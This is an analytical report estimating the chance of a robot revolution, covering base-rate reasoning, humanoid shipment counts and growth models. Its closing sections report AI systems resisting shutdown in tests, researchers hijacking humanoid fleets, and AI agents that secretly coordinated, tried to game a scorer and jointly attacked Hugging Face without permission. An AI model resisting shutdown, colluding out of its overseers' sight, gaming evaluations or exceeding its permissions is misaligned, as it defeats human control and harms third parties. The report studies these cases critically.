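Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, says that Laplace has perhaps been ridiculed more for this than for any other statement. But the figure was for someone who knew only how many times the sun had risen. Laplace added, in a passage quoted in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), that the number would be incomparably greater for someone who understood the days and seasons and saw that "nothing at the present moment can check the sun's course".

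A forecaster can apply the rule to a robot revolution in at least three ways. One is to count the years since the first industrial robot entered service in 1961. That gives 65 years without a revolution, so the chance of one in the next ten years is 10/(65 + 10 + 1), or about 13 per cent. A forecaster who thinks that only humanoids matter might count only the two years in which they have existed in significant numbers. A third way is to count *robot-years*, where one robot-year is one humanoid operating for a year. The forecaster might assume, in round numbers, 10,000 robot-years so far and a billion to come.

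| What counts as a trial | Trials so far (*n*) | Trials ahead (*m*) | Chance of at least one revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since the first industrial robot | 65 | 10 | 13% |
| A year with humanoids in any number | 2 | 10 | 77% |
| A humanoid robot-year | 10,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 99.999% |

### Why the unit decides the answer

The robots' behaviour is the same in every row of the table. The answers differ because the rule starts every forecaster with a 50 per cent chance that the event will happen in the first trial, however a trial is defined. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain that people often interpret this as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 65 years without a revolution, the rule therefore gives a one in 67 chance of revolution next year. After only two such years, it gives a one in four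 chance, or 25 per cent. Most of the 77 per cent comes from that starting assumption, and very little comes from evidence about humanoids.

The robot-year figure, by contrast, is high because the formula makes almost any unseen event nearly certain when there are 100,000 future trials for every past one. It would give the same 99.999 per cent chance to other things no humanoid has done, such as becoming pope. Zabell describes how C. D. Broad showed this weakness in 1918. Under the rule, even a long run of black balls from an urn is poor evidence that all the balls are black, unless the sample is large compared with the whole urn. Many at the time saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

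Robot-years are also a poor unit for estimating the odds of a revolution. They would suit an estimate of how often robots injure people, because a single robot can injure someone by itself. A revolution needs many robots, and a million robots with the same software and the same fault are closer to one trial than to a million independent ones.

Sevilla and Erdil tried to remove part of the problem. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for ten years, and two seismologists want the chance of another ten years without one. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten trials of a year each and gets 11/21, or about 52 per cent. Finer divisions bring the answer closer to 50 per cent. The two seismologists disagree because they began with different assumptions: before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and Byron gave it 1/11. Sevilla and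 Erdil recommend a formula that does not depend on how anyone divides the time. After a period *T* without the event, the chance that it will happen within a further period *t* is

*t*/(*T* + *t*)

This gives 13 per cent for the count from 1961 and 83 per cent for the two years of humanoids. With the correction, the result no longer depends on whether a forecaster counts in days or years, but it still depends on when they start counting. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs badly when there is reason to expect a long wait and the observation period is short. Both are probably true of the two-year count.

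Starting in 1961 has the opposite fault. The industrial robots of that time were arms fixed to the factory floor and could not have overthrown a government, so most of the 65 years were not real opportunities for a revolution. The rule also assumes a constant chance, which *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says is a poor fit for technology because technology improves. It adds that the rule typically overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger here.

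The starting assumption can even reverse the order of the results. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that allows for an event being impossible. In a simple version, the forecaster starts with a 50 per cent belief that the chance is exactly zero and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over all possible chances, as Laplace did with the whole 100 per cent. The ten-year figures then fall from 13 to 0.2 per cent and from 77 to 19 per cent. Ten thousand robot-years without the event, which hardly affected the earlier forecast, now count as strong evidence that it cannot happen. The robot-year figure therefore falls from 99.999 to 0.01 per cent, from the highest of the three to the lowest.

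None of these numbers is worth much as a forecast. The 13 per cent is the least arbitrary, since it uses a calendar that nobody chose with a revolution in mind, but it is still the estimate of someone who knows nothing about robots except their age. The record is evidence against a high, constant annual risk. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, 65 years without an event imply, with 95 per cent confidence, an annual chance below 3/65, or about 4.6 per cent. At that limit, the chance over ten years would still be more than a third.

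### Whether robots have a reference class

Base rates are still useful because people judge stories badly. A detailed account of a robot uprising can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail is another thing that has to come true. Warwick, for example, predicted machine rule without accounting for how often people who challenge a state lose. Violent campaigns have failed outright 61 per cent of the time, and coups about half the time, even though plotters could choose when to strike. Anyone who expects robots to win easily should be able to explain why robots would do better than these human challengers.

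Base rates are most useful for estimating the odds of a robot-backed coup, because its plotters would be human. Powell and Thyne's figures imply an average of 3.7 successful coups a year between 1950 and 2010. If one in a hundred future successful coups depended on humanoids (an invented share), there would be one about every 27 years at that rate. At the 2003 to 2010 rate of about 1.5 successful coups a year, there would be one about every 67 years.

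The usual objection to using base rates here is that a new kind of actor has no reference class. Haiti shows how base rates can mislead. In 1790, a forecaster who knew the history of slave revolts would have put the chance of a lasting victory close to zero, but Haiti's rebels had won independence by 1804. Robots differ from past rebels even more than Haiti's did, because people have never been able to copy themselves or switch one another off by radio.

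This is a serious objection to giving a precise probability, but it isn't evidence that the probability is high. The same forecaster would have been right about nearly every other slave revolt. If robots have no reference class, we have no good basis for confidently predicting a revolution or ruling one out.

Data on past coups and campaigns can help estimate whether an armed challenge to a state would succeed, after adjusting for the possibility that robots could be copied or shut down remotely. But estimating the chance that robots would make such a challenge without human orders requires evidence from the robots themselves, because soldiers and protesters have motives that robots may not have.

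## How many humanoid robots there are and what they can do

Manufacturers shipped about 54,000 humanoid robots between January 2025 and September 2026, roughly one for every 150,000 people on Earth. Most of these robots entertain crowds, guide visitors or produce data for training other robots. They can run and do backflips, but they struggle with jobs that need skilful hands. Forecasts of a billion or more humanoids by the middle of the century come mainly from investment banks.

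### Counting the robots

The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 humanoid robot installations worldwide in 2025 (Bug, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*, 2026). It counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (Counterpoint Research, *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026), and more than 38,000 in the first nine months (ITHome, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). The 2025 installations and the 2026 shipments add up to about 54,000 robots.

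Nobody has counted the robots in working order, and the number could be higher or lower than this total. The total leaves out robots from before 2025, but it includes some newer ones that will have broken down or gone into storage.

The table shows each maker's share of the firm's count. A dash means that the maker was outside the top five.

| Maker | Country | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
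|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | 31% | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | China | 27% | 31% | 26.1% |
| UBTECH | China | Just over 5% | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Galbot | China | – | 5% | 5.0% |
| Booster Robotics | China | – | – | 5.3% |
| Leju | China | 5% | 2.9% | – |
| Tesla | United States | Nearly 5% | – | – |
| All makers | | 16,000 | Over 22,000 | Over 16,000 |

The companies' own production claims provide a rough check on market researchers' shipment estimates. AgiBot told reporters that it had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which is consistent with the estimates. Unitree said in the summer that it had built 18,000 two-legged robots, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), but the estimates of its shipments from January 2025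 to June 2026 add up to only about 11,000. Sales before 2025 may explain part of the gap.

Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to the California firm Smart Analytics Global, cited in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The American companies Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). These figures show where companies build robots, many of which may work in other countries.

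### Why the counts disagree

Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint counted 22,000. A Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026). For 2025, the consultancy Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counted about 7,000 sales.

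Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. AgiBot's G series has a human-like upper body on wheels, and Unitree argues that a machine without legs should not qualify. The IFR does not require legs, but its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts only full-size machines taller than 140 centimetres. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), the IFR also excludes consumer and military humanoids, so any robot soldiers a ruler bought would not appear in its total.

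By any of these counts, humanoids are a tiny minority of robots. Factories had about 5.08 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026). The total was up 9 per cent from about 4.66 million in 2024, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). There are therefore more than 90 industrial robots for every humanoid that manufacturers have shipped since the start of 2025. Most industrial robots are still fixed in one place.

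### Sold, working and remotely operated

Only about 18 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 3,900 robots, went into manufacturing (12.8 per cent) and logistics (4.9 per cent), according to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web. Entertainment took 33.6 per cent, research and the production of training data took 27 per cent, and another 19 per cent guided people in public places.

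Smart Analytics Global reported that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments in the same period. The apparent conflict with Counterpoint's figures may come from how the two firms label uses. Robots that dance at trade fairs earn money for their owners, and if such entertainment counts as a commercial use, Counterpoint's categories also add up to about 70 per cent.

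Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to generate data for AI models. Carmakers were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots in their plants.

The largest deployments are in services. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong's theme parks in China by the end of 2026, and Galbot's robots now work routinely in pharmacies, according to ITHome. AgiBot's wheeled robots also load and unload parts on production lines. But Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

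People steer some working robots from a distance. The IFR warned that most present applications are specialised and "often require human teleoperation", although its own definition requires a humanoid to operate autonomously. None of the shipment counts separates robots that act alone from robots that people steer.

The threat of a robot revolt depends on how many robots can act without an operator, which is smaller than the number sold by an unknown amount. Plotters could still use remote-controlled robots in a coup if they had enough loyal operators. But an operator can refuse an order just as a soldier can, so remote control weakens the main attraction of a robot guard, which is that it won't refuse orders.

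### A billion robots by 2050

The best-known long-range projection is in *The Rise of Androids Among Human Populations* (IPS, 2025) by Joseph Chamie, a demographer and former director of the United Nations Population Division. He put the number of androids, his word for humanoid robots, at about 10,000 worldwide in 2025 and 1 billion in 2050. He cited the United Nations and the investment bank Morgan Stanley as the sources for his table of human and robot numbers. The 1 billion figure is Morgan Stanley's market forecast, not the result of a demographic model of his own.

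Going from 10,000 to 1 billion means multiplying the stock by 100,000 in 25 years. The yearly growth factor is

100,000^(1/25) ≈ 1.585

or about 58 per cent a year. At that rate the stock doubles about every 18 months for 25 years. The starting figure is probably too low, since most estimates put shipments in 2025 alone above 10,000, but this hardly matters. Starting from 20,000 would still require growth of about 54 per cent a year.

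The industry is now growing faster than that. Counterpoint Research expected shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, up 210 per cent on 2025. Growth is easy to sustain while it means a few tens of thousands of extra machines, but it gets much harder as the stock grows. At a steady 58 per cent, the stock would reach about 630 million in 2049, and manufacturers would have to add another 370 million the next year. For comparison, companies sold 34.2 million consumer robots of all kinds in 2025.

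Bank of America projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, about 62 per cent of them in homes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). Its analysts argue that ageing populations and labour shortages will make humanoids attractive even before they match human ability. They also expect the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid, which cost about $35,000 in 2025, to cost less than $17,000 by 2030.

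Both banks earn money when companies issue shares and investors trade them, so they benefit from enthusiasm about a new industry. That is a reason for caution, but it does not make their numbers wrong. Comparing their short-term forecasts with actual shipments is a better test. Bank of America forecast 90,000 shipments for 2026. Counterpoint counted 38,000 by the end of September, so manufacturers would need to ship 52,000 in the last quarter to meet the forecast, more than three times as many as in the previous quarter. If the Chinese industry group's much higher count is right, the forecast is within reach, so forecasts of robot numbers need to specify which count will be used to judge them.

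Forecasts for 2030 also differ widely. Bank of America expects 1.2 million shipments that year, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million.

### A population model for robots

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) works out the conditions under which humanoids could become as numerous as people. It treats robots as a population, like humans or bacteria, and first distinguishes two ways a population can grow.

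In *direct* growth, something outside the population makes new members. If a human-run factory builds 1,000 robots a year, a stock of 10,000 rises to 11,000 and then 12,000, whatever the existing robots do. In *replicative* growth, existing members help make new ones. If every ten robots build one more each year, 10,000 robots become 11,000 and then 12,100, because the new robots also build. Human populations grow replicatively, but people and conventional factories still make humanoid robots, so the number of robots grows directly.

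No census of humanoid robots exists, so the three researchers based their population model on two *scenario anchors* taken from other people's estimates: Chamie's 10,000 in 2025 and Morgan Stanley's billion in 2050. For the years between, they assumed that growth would follow the same pattern as in a Morgan Stanley forecast for the United States, which has 8.4 million humanoids in 2040 and 62.7 million in 2050. The 2040 figure is 13.4 per cent of the 2050 one, so they put the world total for 2040 at 13.4 per cent of a billion, or 134 million.

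**The baseline.** They then fitted an equation to these points:

d*a*/d*t* = (*q* + *ra*) × exp(*Ka*^γ)

Here *a* is the number of robots in billions, and *q* is direct production, about 10,500 robots a year. The term *ra* represents human industry expanding as the market grows. Because the fitted *K* is negative, the exponential slows growth as robots become common. γ controls how the slowdown is spread over time.

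This equation matched the points much better than simpler growth curves did. But Zaccone and colleagues note that the points are themselves forecasts, so a good fit is no evidence that the curve will predict real sales. Early shipments have been higher than the equation implies. It gives a stock of about 34,000 robots one year after the 2025 starting point, while shipments since January 2025 had reached 54,000 by September 2026.

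If the same trend continued after 2050, there would be 3.96 billion humanoids and 10.19 billion people in 2100. With only human-run factories making them, humanoids would not become as numerous as people this century.

**Robots that build robots.** The model then adds a second source of growth, in which robots do some of the work of making robots. Whether this source can sustain itself depends on what the researchers call the production-feedback number:

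P = (*r*/δ) × exp(*K* × *a*)

The letters *r* and *K* have new meanings here. *r* is the number of new robots that each existing robot contributes per year. δ (delta) is the fraction of robots that retire each year, so 1/δ is the average service life. *K* describes how a robot's productivity changes with the size of the stock. It might be positive because robots can specialise as their numbers grow, or negative because they compete for scarce materials.

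If the robot population stays roughly constant, P is the number of robots an average robot helps to build before it wears out. Robots more than replace themselves if P is above 1, but if it is below 1, the population shrinks unless human-run factories make up the difference.

Take an invented case in which *r* = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and there is no feedback, so *K* = 0. Then

P = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5

Each robot lasts five years on average and helps to build half a robot in that time. A million such robots would build about 100,000 in the first year and lose about 200,000. Without human factories, about 368,000 would remain after ten years. If the robots lasted twenty years, P, the number of robots each one helps to build in its lifetime, would rise from 0.5 to 2, and the population would grow even if each robot still built at the same rate.

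Positive feedback can stop a robot population from shrinking only if the population is already large. With *K* = 0.1, P would reach 1 in this example only with a stock of about 6.9 billion robots. Negative feedback limits the size of a growing population. If *r* were 0.3 and *K* were −0.1, growth would stop at about 4.1 billion robots.

A population grows when additions exceed losses, which is close to a truism, so the threshold is more useful as a guide to what to measure than as a finding. Nobody yet has the data to estimate *r*. Robots would also have to take over mining, energy, chip production and assembly before they could do without people, and a single number doesn't show their progress in each. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring how much of robot manufacturing robots do themselves.

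A P below 1 would be a serious weakness in a revolt. Rebels who destroyed or lost the human-run factories would slowly dwindle, like the victorious robots in *R.U.R.* But in the invented case above, half the robots would still be working after nearly seven years, and they might use that time to force people to keep the factories open. In a coup or a hijacking, the factories might keep running without interruption.

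### When robots might outnumber people

The model's dates for parity, when there are as many humanoids as humans, vary widely. The table's middle column shows the net rate at which each robot adds others through robot-run production, before any feedback.

| Scenario | Net rate per year | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run factories only | 0 | Not by 2100 |
| Robots help from 2050, *K* = −0.05 | 0.04 | About 2100 |
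| Robots help from 2050, no feedback | 0.04 | About 2090 |
| Robots help from 2050, *K* = +0.05 | 0.04 | About 2083 |
| Robots help from 2035, *K* = +0.10 | 0.205 | About 2050 |

The last scenario is a deliberately extreme test, not a forecast. To reach parity in 2050, the stock of robots would have to grow at a constant 73.5 per cent a year for 25 years, compared with 58 per cent to reach Morgan Stanley's figure of one billion.

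To see how much their assumptions mattered, the researchers tried 4,096 combinations of starting stocks, service lives and other inputs, this time leaving out human-run factories once robots began building robots. For parity by 2100, the required *r* had a median of 0.178 and fell between 0.095 and 0.340 in 95 per cent of the combinations. At the median, a robot would have to help build about two others in its lifetime. Because the researchers chose which combinations to try, these percentages are not the odds of parity. Service life affected the required *r* most, and the number of humanoids in 2025 affected it least.

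Forecasters have overestimated growth with positive feedback before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the history of human population with a curve that rose to infinity on 13 November 2026, but the world had 8.2 billion people in 2025. Zaccone and colleagues show that this curve is a simplified version of their own equation with a positive *K*. They warn against extending such curves too far, because shortages or policy would eventually slow the growth.

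They also stress that parity is "about numbers only". It does not imply that robots have political power or goals of their own, or that they have displaced humans. This limits what we can infer from the model about a revolution, since a few thousand robot guards in one capital might be enough for a coup.

The economic importance of humanoids depends on how much work they do as well as how many there are. If one humanoid did as much useful work as three people (another invented figure), a billion of them would match three billion workers, long before there were as many humanoids as people. For gradual displacement, total useful work is a better measure than a headcount.

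### What they can do

Humanoid robots are best at moving their whole bodies. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus in *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that they can do backflips, dance in step and run a half-marathon faster than a human. Dancing in step is poor evidence that they could organise a revolt, because robots can perform a shared routine without making any decisions.

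Their hands are much worse. Goldberg said that humanoids still cannot tie a sneaker or chop vegetables, and that reliable handling of objects is essential to jobs "from agriculture to zookeeping". He thought a humanoid might manage as a night watchman, because it would only have to walk around. This matters for political control, since patrolling a corridor or blocking a door takes less skill than cooking dinner. Searching a building, restraining a person without injury or repairing a power station would take far more skill.

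Robots also need people to keep them running. Humanoids run on batteries, so people who controlled the charging stations could stop a fleet by waiting for the batteries to run out. The IFR lists high maintenance costs among the obstacles to wider use. Round-the-clock use in shops also exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Morgan Stanley assumes that owners will replace their humanoids every eight years. Spare parts are another difficulty. According to Taralej, Elon Musk has said that almost all the components of Tesla's Optimus humanoid are new and have no established supply chain. Robots that rebelled in the near future would depend on human miners, chipmakers and mechanics for every repair.

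### How fast they might improve

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has called Musk's vision of domestic humanoids "pure fantasy thinking", as Lichtenberg reports. He expects successful robots to have wheels and not to look human. If he is right, a machine takeover is less likely to require humanoids. Models such as AgiBot's G series already have wheels, which supports that part of his prediction, though most market researchers still count them as humanoids.

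Goldberg accepts that companies are building humanoids in large numbers but says they are "not being deployed to do useful work". He thinks it is very unclear when they will be able to do what humans can. Most of the roboticists at a debate he attended shared his doubts about robots replacing human workers.

The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* expects faster progress, saying "Workable humanoids do not look far off." It concedes that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet, even as language models may have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem dating from 1859. This contrast may suggest either that AI could soon make robots far more capable or that AI's intellectual abilities are little help with physical tasks.

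The disagreement is about whether dexterity will improve with more data, as language models did. Manufacturers are acting on the assumption that it will, which is why more than a quarter of new humanoids go into research and data production. Many manufacturers now train models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. Some developers combine these with world models, which predict what will happen next, to help robots complete long tasks. Collecting data for this training costs more than collecting text, because someone usually has to move a physical robot or demonstrate the task.

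Sales to factories and warehouses will be an early test. According to Lichtenberg, Counterpoint predicted that logistics, car plants and other manufacturing would take 72 per cent of humanoid installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics took about 18 per cent. That share has been rising, but it would have to quadruple to meet the prediction. So far the evidence favours Goldberg. Repeat orders from factories would be stronger evidence for the faster view than another record half-marathon, because they would show that factories thought the robots were worth paying for after a trial.

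## Tests and incidents in which machines disobeyed or were hijacked

Researchers have hijacked humanoid robots, and AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps) have coordinated an attack without permission. Nobody has documented a humanoid pursuing a political aim. Since most humanoids still entertain people or produce data, most evidence of their misbehaviour comes from short videos of accidents. These videos can show that a robot is dangerous to stand next to, but seldom why it moved. Security demonstrations and controlled tests are better evidence because the people running them know what instructions the machine received.

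*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) divides the physical harm robots can do into purposeful harm, such as an attack by someone who has taken control of a robot, and accidental harm. Causes of accidental harm include broken hardware, misunderstood surroundings and "misaligned behavior", in which a machine pursues something its makers did not intend. Of these causes, only misaligned behavior would be an early sign of a robot revolt.

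### Humanoids that hit people

In China, a Unitree G1 dancing for an audience turned unexpectedly towards the front row, hitting one child in the face with its outstretched arm and grazing another, according to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026). Herda's *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (2026) reported in June that a robot had kicked a small child in the stomach at a public showing, and left open who was to blame. At a festival in a Beijing park, a Unitree robot meant to dance with people flailed its limbs until the organisers cut its power. UNN's *Chinese Unitree robot attacked dancers during a performance in Beijing* attributed this to a malfunction, despite using the word "attacked" in its title.

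In September 2026, a humanoid at another Chinese demonstration kicked the remote controller out of its engineer's hands. He picked it up and regained control, and nobody was hurt, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. Neither the developers nor the authorities announced a cause. The robot finished with a martial-arts bow, so the kicks may have been part of a routine that it performed too close to him, rather than a sign that it was escaping control.

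Infobae attributes most documented cases to faults in software or calibration. This is plausible, but no regulator appears to have published an investigation of a humanoid accident. Investigators have explained accidents with industrial robots in much more detail. At Tesla's factory in Austin, a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer and dug its claws into his back and arm. An official report found that somebody had forgotten to switch it off. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes the death in 2018 of a 63-year-old worker who adjusted a sensor, asked the operator to restart the robots and watched them complete two cycles. During the third, the worker walked into one robot's area and the arm came down. The arm had already gone through its cycle twice, so there is little reason to suspect anything but an accident.

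More humanoids will cause more accidents even if they become no less obedient. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day. An increase in accident videos is therefore poor evidence that robots are becoming more disobedient. Robots resisting correction would be better evidence. In these accidents, people stopped the robots by switching them off or regaining control, and the robots did not resist.

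### The robot that "fought back" in a shop

The most famous apparent exception is a video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, which spread in September 2026. A customer tries to shake hands with a humanoid, then pushes its shoulder. Seconds later the robot takes up a fighting stance and kicks towards him until two men restrain it. News outlets ran the clip under headlines such as The Free Press Journal's *Humanoid robot attacks man after being pushed at Russian electronics store*.

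Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* traced the video to the shop's own Instagram account, where joke advertisements present the robot as a "technical consultant". The reporter thought the footage was probably a staged advertisement rather than AI-generated. An employee seems to touch the robot's back just before it starts fighting, which may have switched on a fight mode. A woman behind the counter hardly reacts. Chip.pl, which identified the robot as a Unitree G1, said the men were certainly acting. It also cited a report that the video's creator had set up several accounts to spread it.

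Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* notes that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could have produced the same movements, so the video would not show that the robot was angry even if the shop did not stage the scene. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* suggests that a shoved humanoid may step and swing its arms to recover its balance, and that a bad sensor reading could keep it moving towards the person who pushed it. Cutting the motors at the first contact would prevent this, but the robot might then fall on someone.

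News reports disagree even about the start of the Saratov video. Infobae and Tom's Guide say the robot did not offer its hand, while Chip.pl says it did. Snopes found that another video, which went viral in 2023 and showed a robot shooting at targets, was computer-generated from a performance by a man in a costume. Rare, dramatic clips also spread more on social media than videos of a robot standing still when pushed. The Saratov video should hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds of a revolt, since an advertisement, a fault and a rebellion could all look the same on camera.

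### Hijacked humanoids

The evidence that outsiders can take control of humanoids is much better. In late 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security firm DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid costing about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) and OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* both report that the attack then spread from that robot to others. A satirical column in The American Conservative described the first robot punching a mannequin to the ground before nearby robots attacked other mannequins.

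The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work on robots in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the machines and the conditions. The robots were also close together, and an attack would be harder to spread across a city unless the attacker could reach the robots through the internet or the manufacturer.

DARKNAVY sells security services, so it benefits from alarm about insecure robots, but a journalist has seen one of its attacks work. Qiao (2025) reported in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* that a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its own controller after about a minute. It then rushed at the news outlet's reporter on Qu's command, swinging its fist. The firm also took control of a four-legged robot from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, in an hour.

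Unitree does not appear to have replied publicly to the Shanghai demonstration. It did reply to a related finding that the same researchers presented in Hamburg that December, when they reported taking control of a G1 remotely. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree said it could close that vulnerability only in its next generation of hardware. Robots it had already sold would therefore remain vulnerable. The researchers put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000, but Unitree later claimed to have built only 18,000 two-legged robots of all models.

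This weakness may lessen as the industry matures. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that robot makers often ship their products with developer access, which is convenient for research customers, while carmakers usually switch it off in finished products. Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Deep Robotics and EngineAI, another Chinese maker, had not done so by that December.

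Fleet hijacking is the only one of the four pathways to a robot revolution whose first step people have carried out with real humanoids. But a hijacker would gain political power only if the government depended on the robots.

### Tests of resistance to shutdown

Testing whether a robot might disobey everyone is harder than testing whether someone can hijack it, because researchers have to create a situation in which obedience conflicts with the robot's task.

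In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog had to patrol a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, doing so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials. With only ten physical trials, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so it does not show that the model resisted less often in the physical robot than in simulation. In simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

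The main alternative explanation is that such models misunderstand which instruction takes priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one of Palisade's earlier tests, which involved software and no robot. Based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, it concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish its task. When the researchers told the model that accepting shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

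Clear instructions have not stopped every model from resisting shutdown. In software tests reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instruction. Different instructions may partly explain why DeepMind's result differed. Orders to finish a task and not to interfere with shutdown can conflict, and telling a model that shutdown has priority resolves the conflict.

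DeepMind's explanation makes the behaviour sound less sinister, but it fits Omohundro's shutdown argument, which requires only that a machine have an unfinished goal. DeepMind's result also supports his caveat that designers can counteract the tendency. The robot dog acted alone and resisted one person at one moment. To threaten a government, it would have had to plan beyond its patrol and act with many other robots.

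### The Hugging Face attack

The strongest evidence that machines can act together without permission comes from software. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

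These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work (METR, 2026).

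The investigators found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had found a way to cheat, but expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers, so they looked for information that would help them get past this check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Greenblatt (2026) described the attack as an offshoot of this wider cheating.

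The agents developed a division of labour. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also adopted rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. They followed these rules sensibly in many cases, but one agent invited objections to a risky plan and waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead.

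Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Tullock's paradox predicts that self-interested human rebels will avoid such sacrifices. But many of these agents had little to lose, because they were near the end of their computing budgets or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Another agent abandoned its experiment because it judged the risk to its own score too high. The incident is therefore only partial evidence that the paradox does not apply to machines.

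At the height of the attack, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, after one of them confirmed that an early break-in had worked. This looks like a cascade in Granovetter's threshold model, but the agents may have been responding to the news of success rather than to the number that had joined. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of the same research model, so they may have reacted to the news in the same way.

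The agents' training may also explain much of their cooperation. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and agents may have taken requests from others as instructions. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, which made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

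Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. Training and impossible tasks may explain why the agents cooperated, but the cooperation was still real. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, yet hundreds of them organised an attack within days. Anyone who argues that robots could not revolt because machines cannot organise a revolt without human help now has to explain why robots would differ from these agents.

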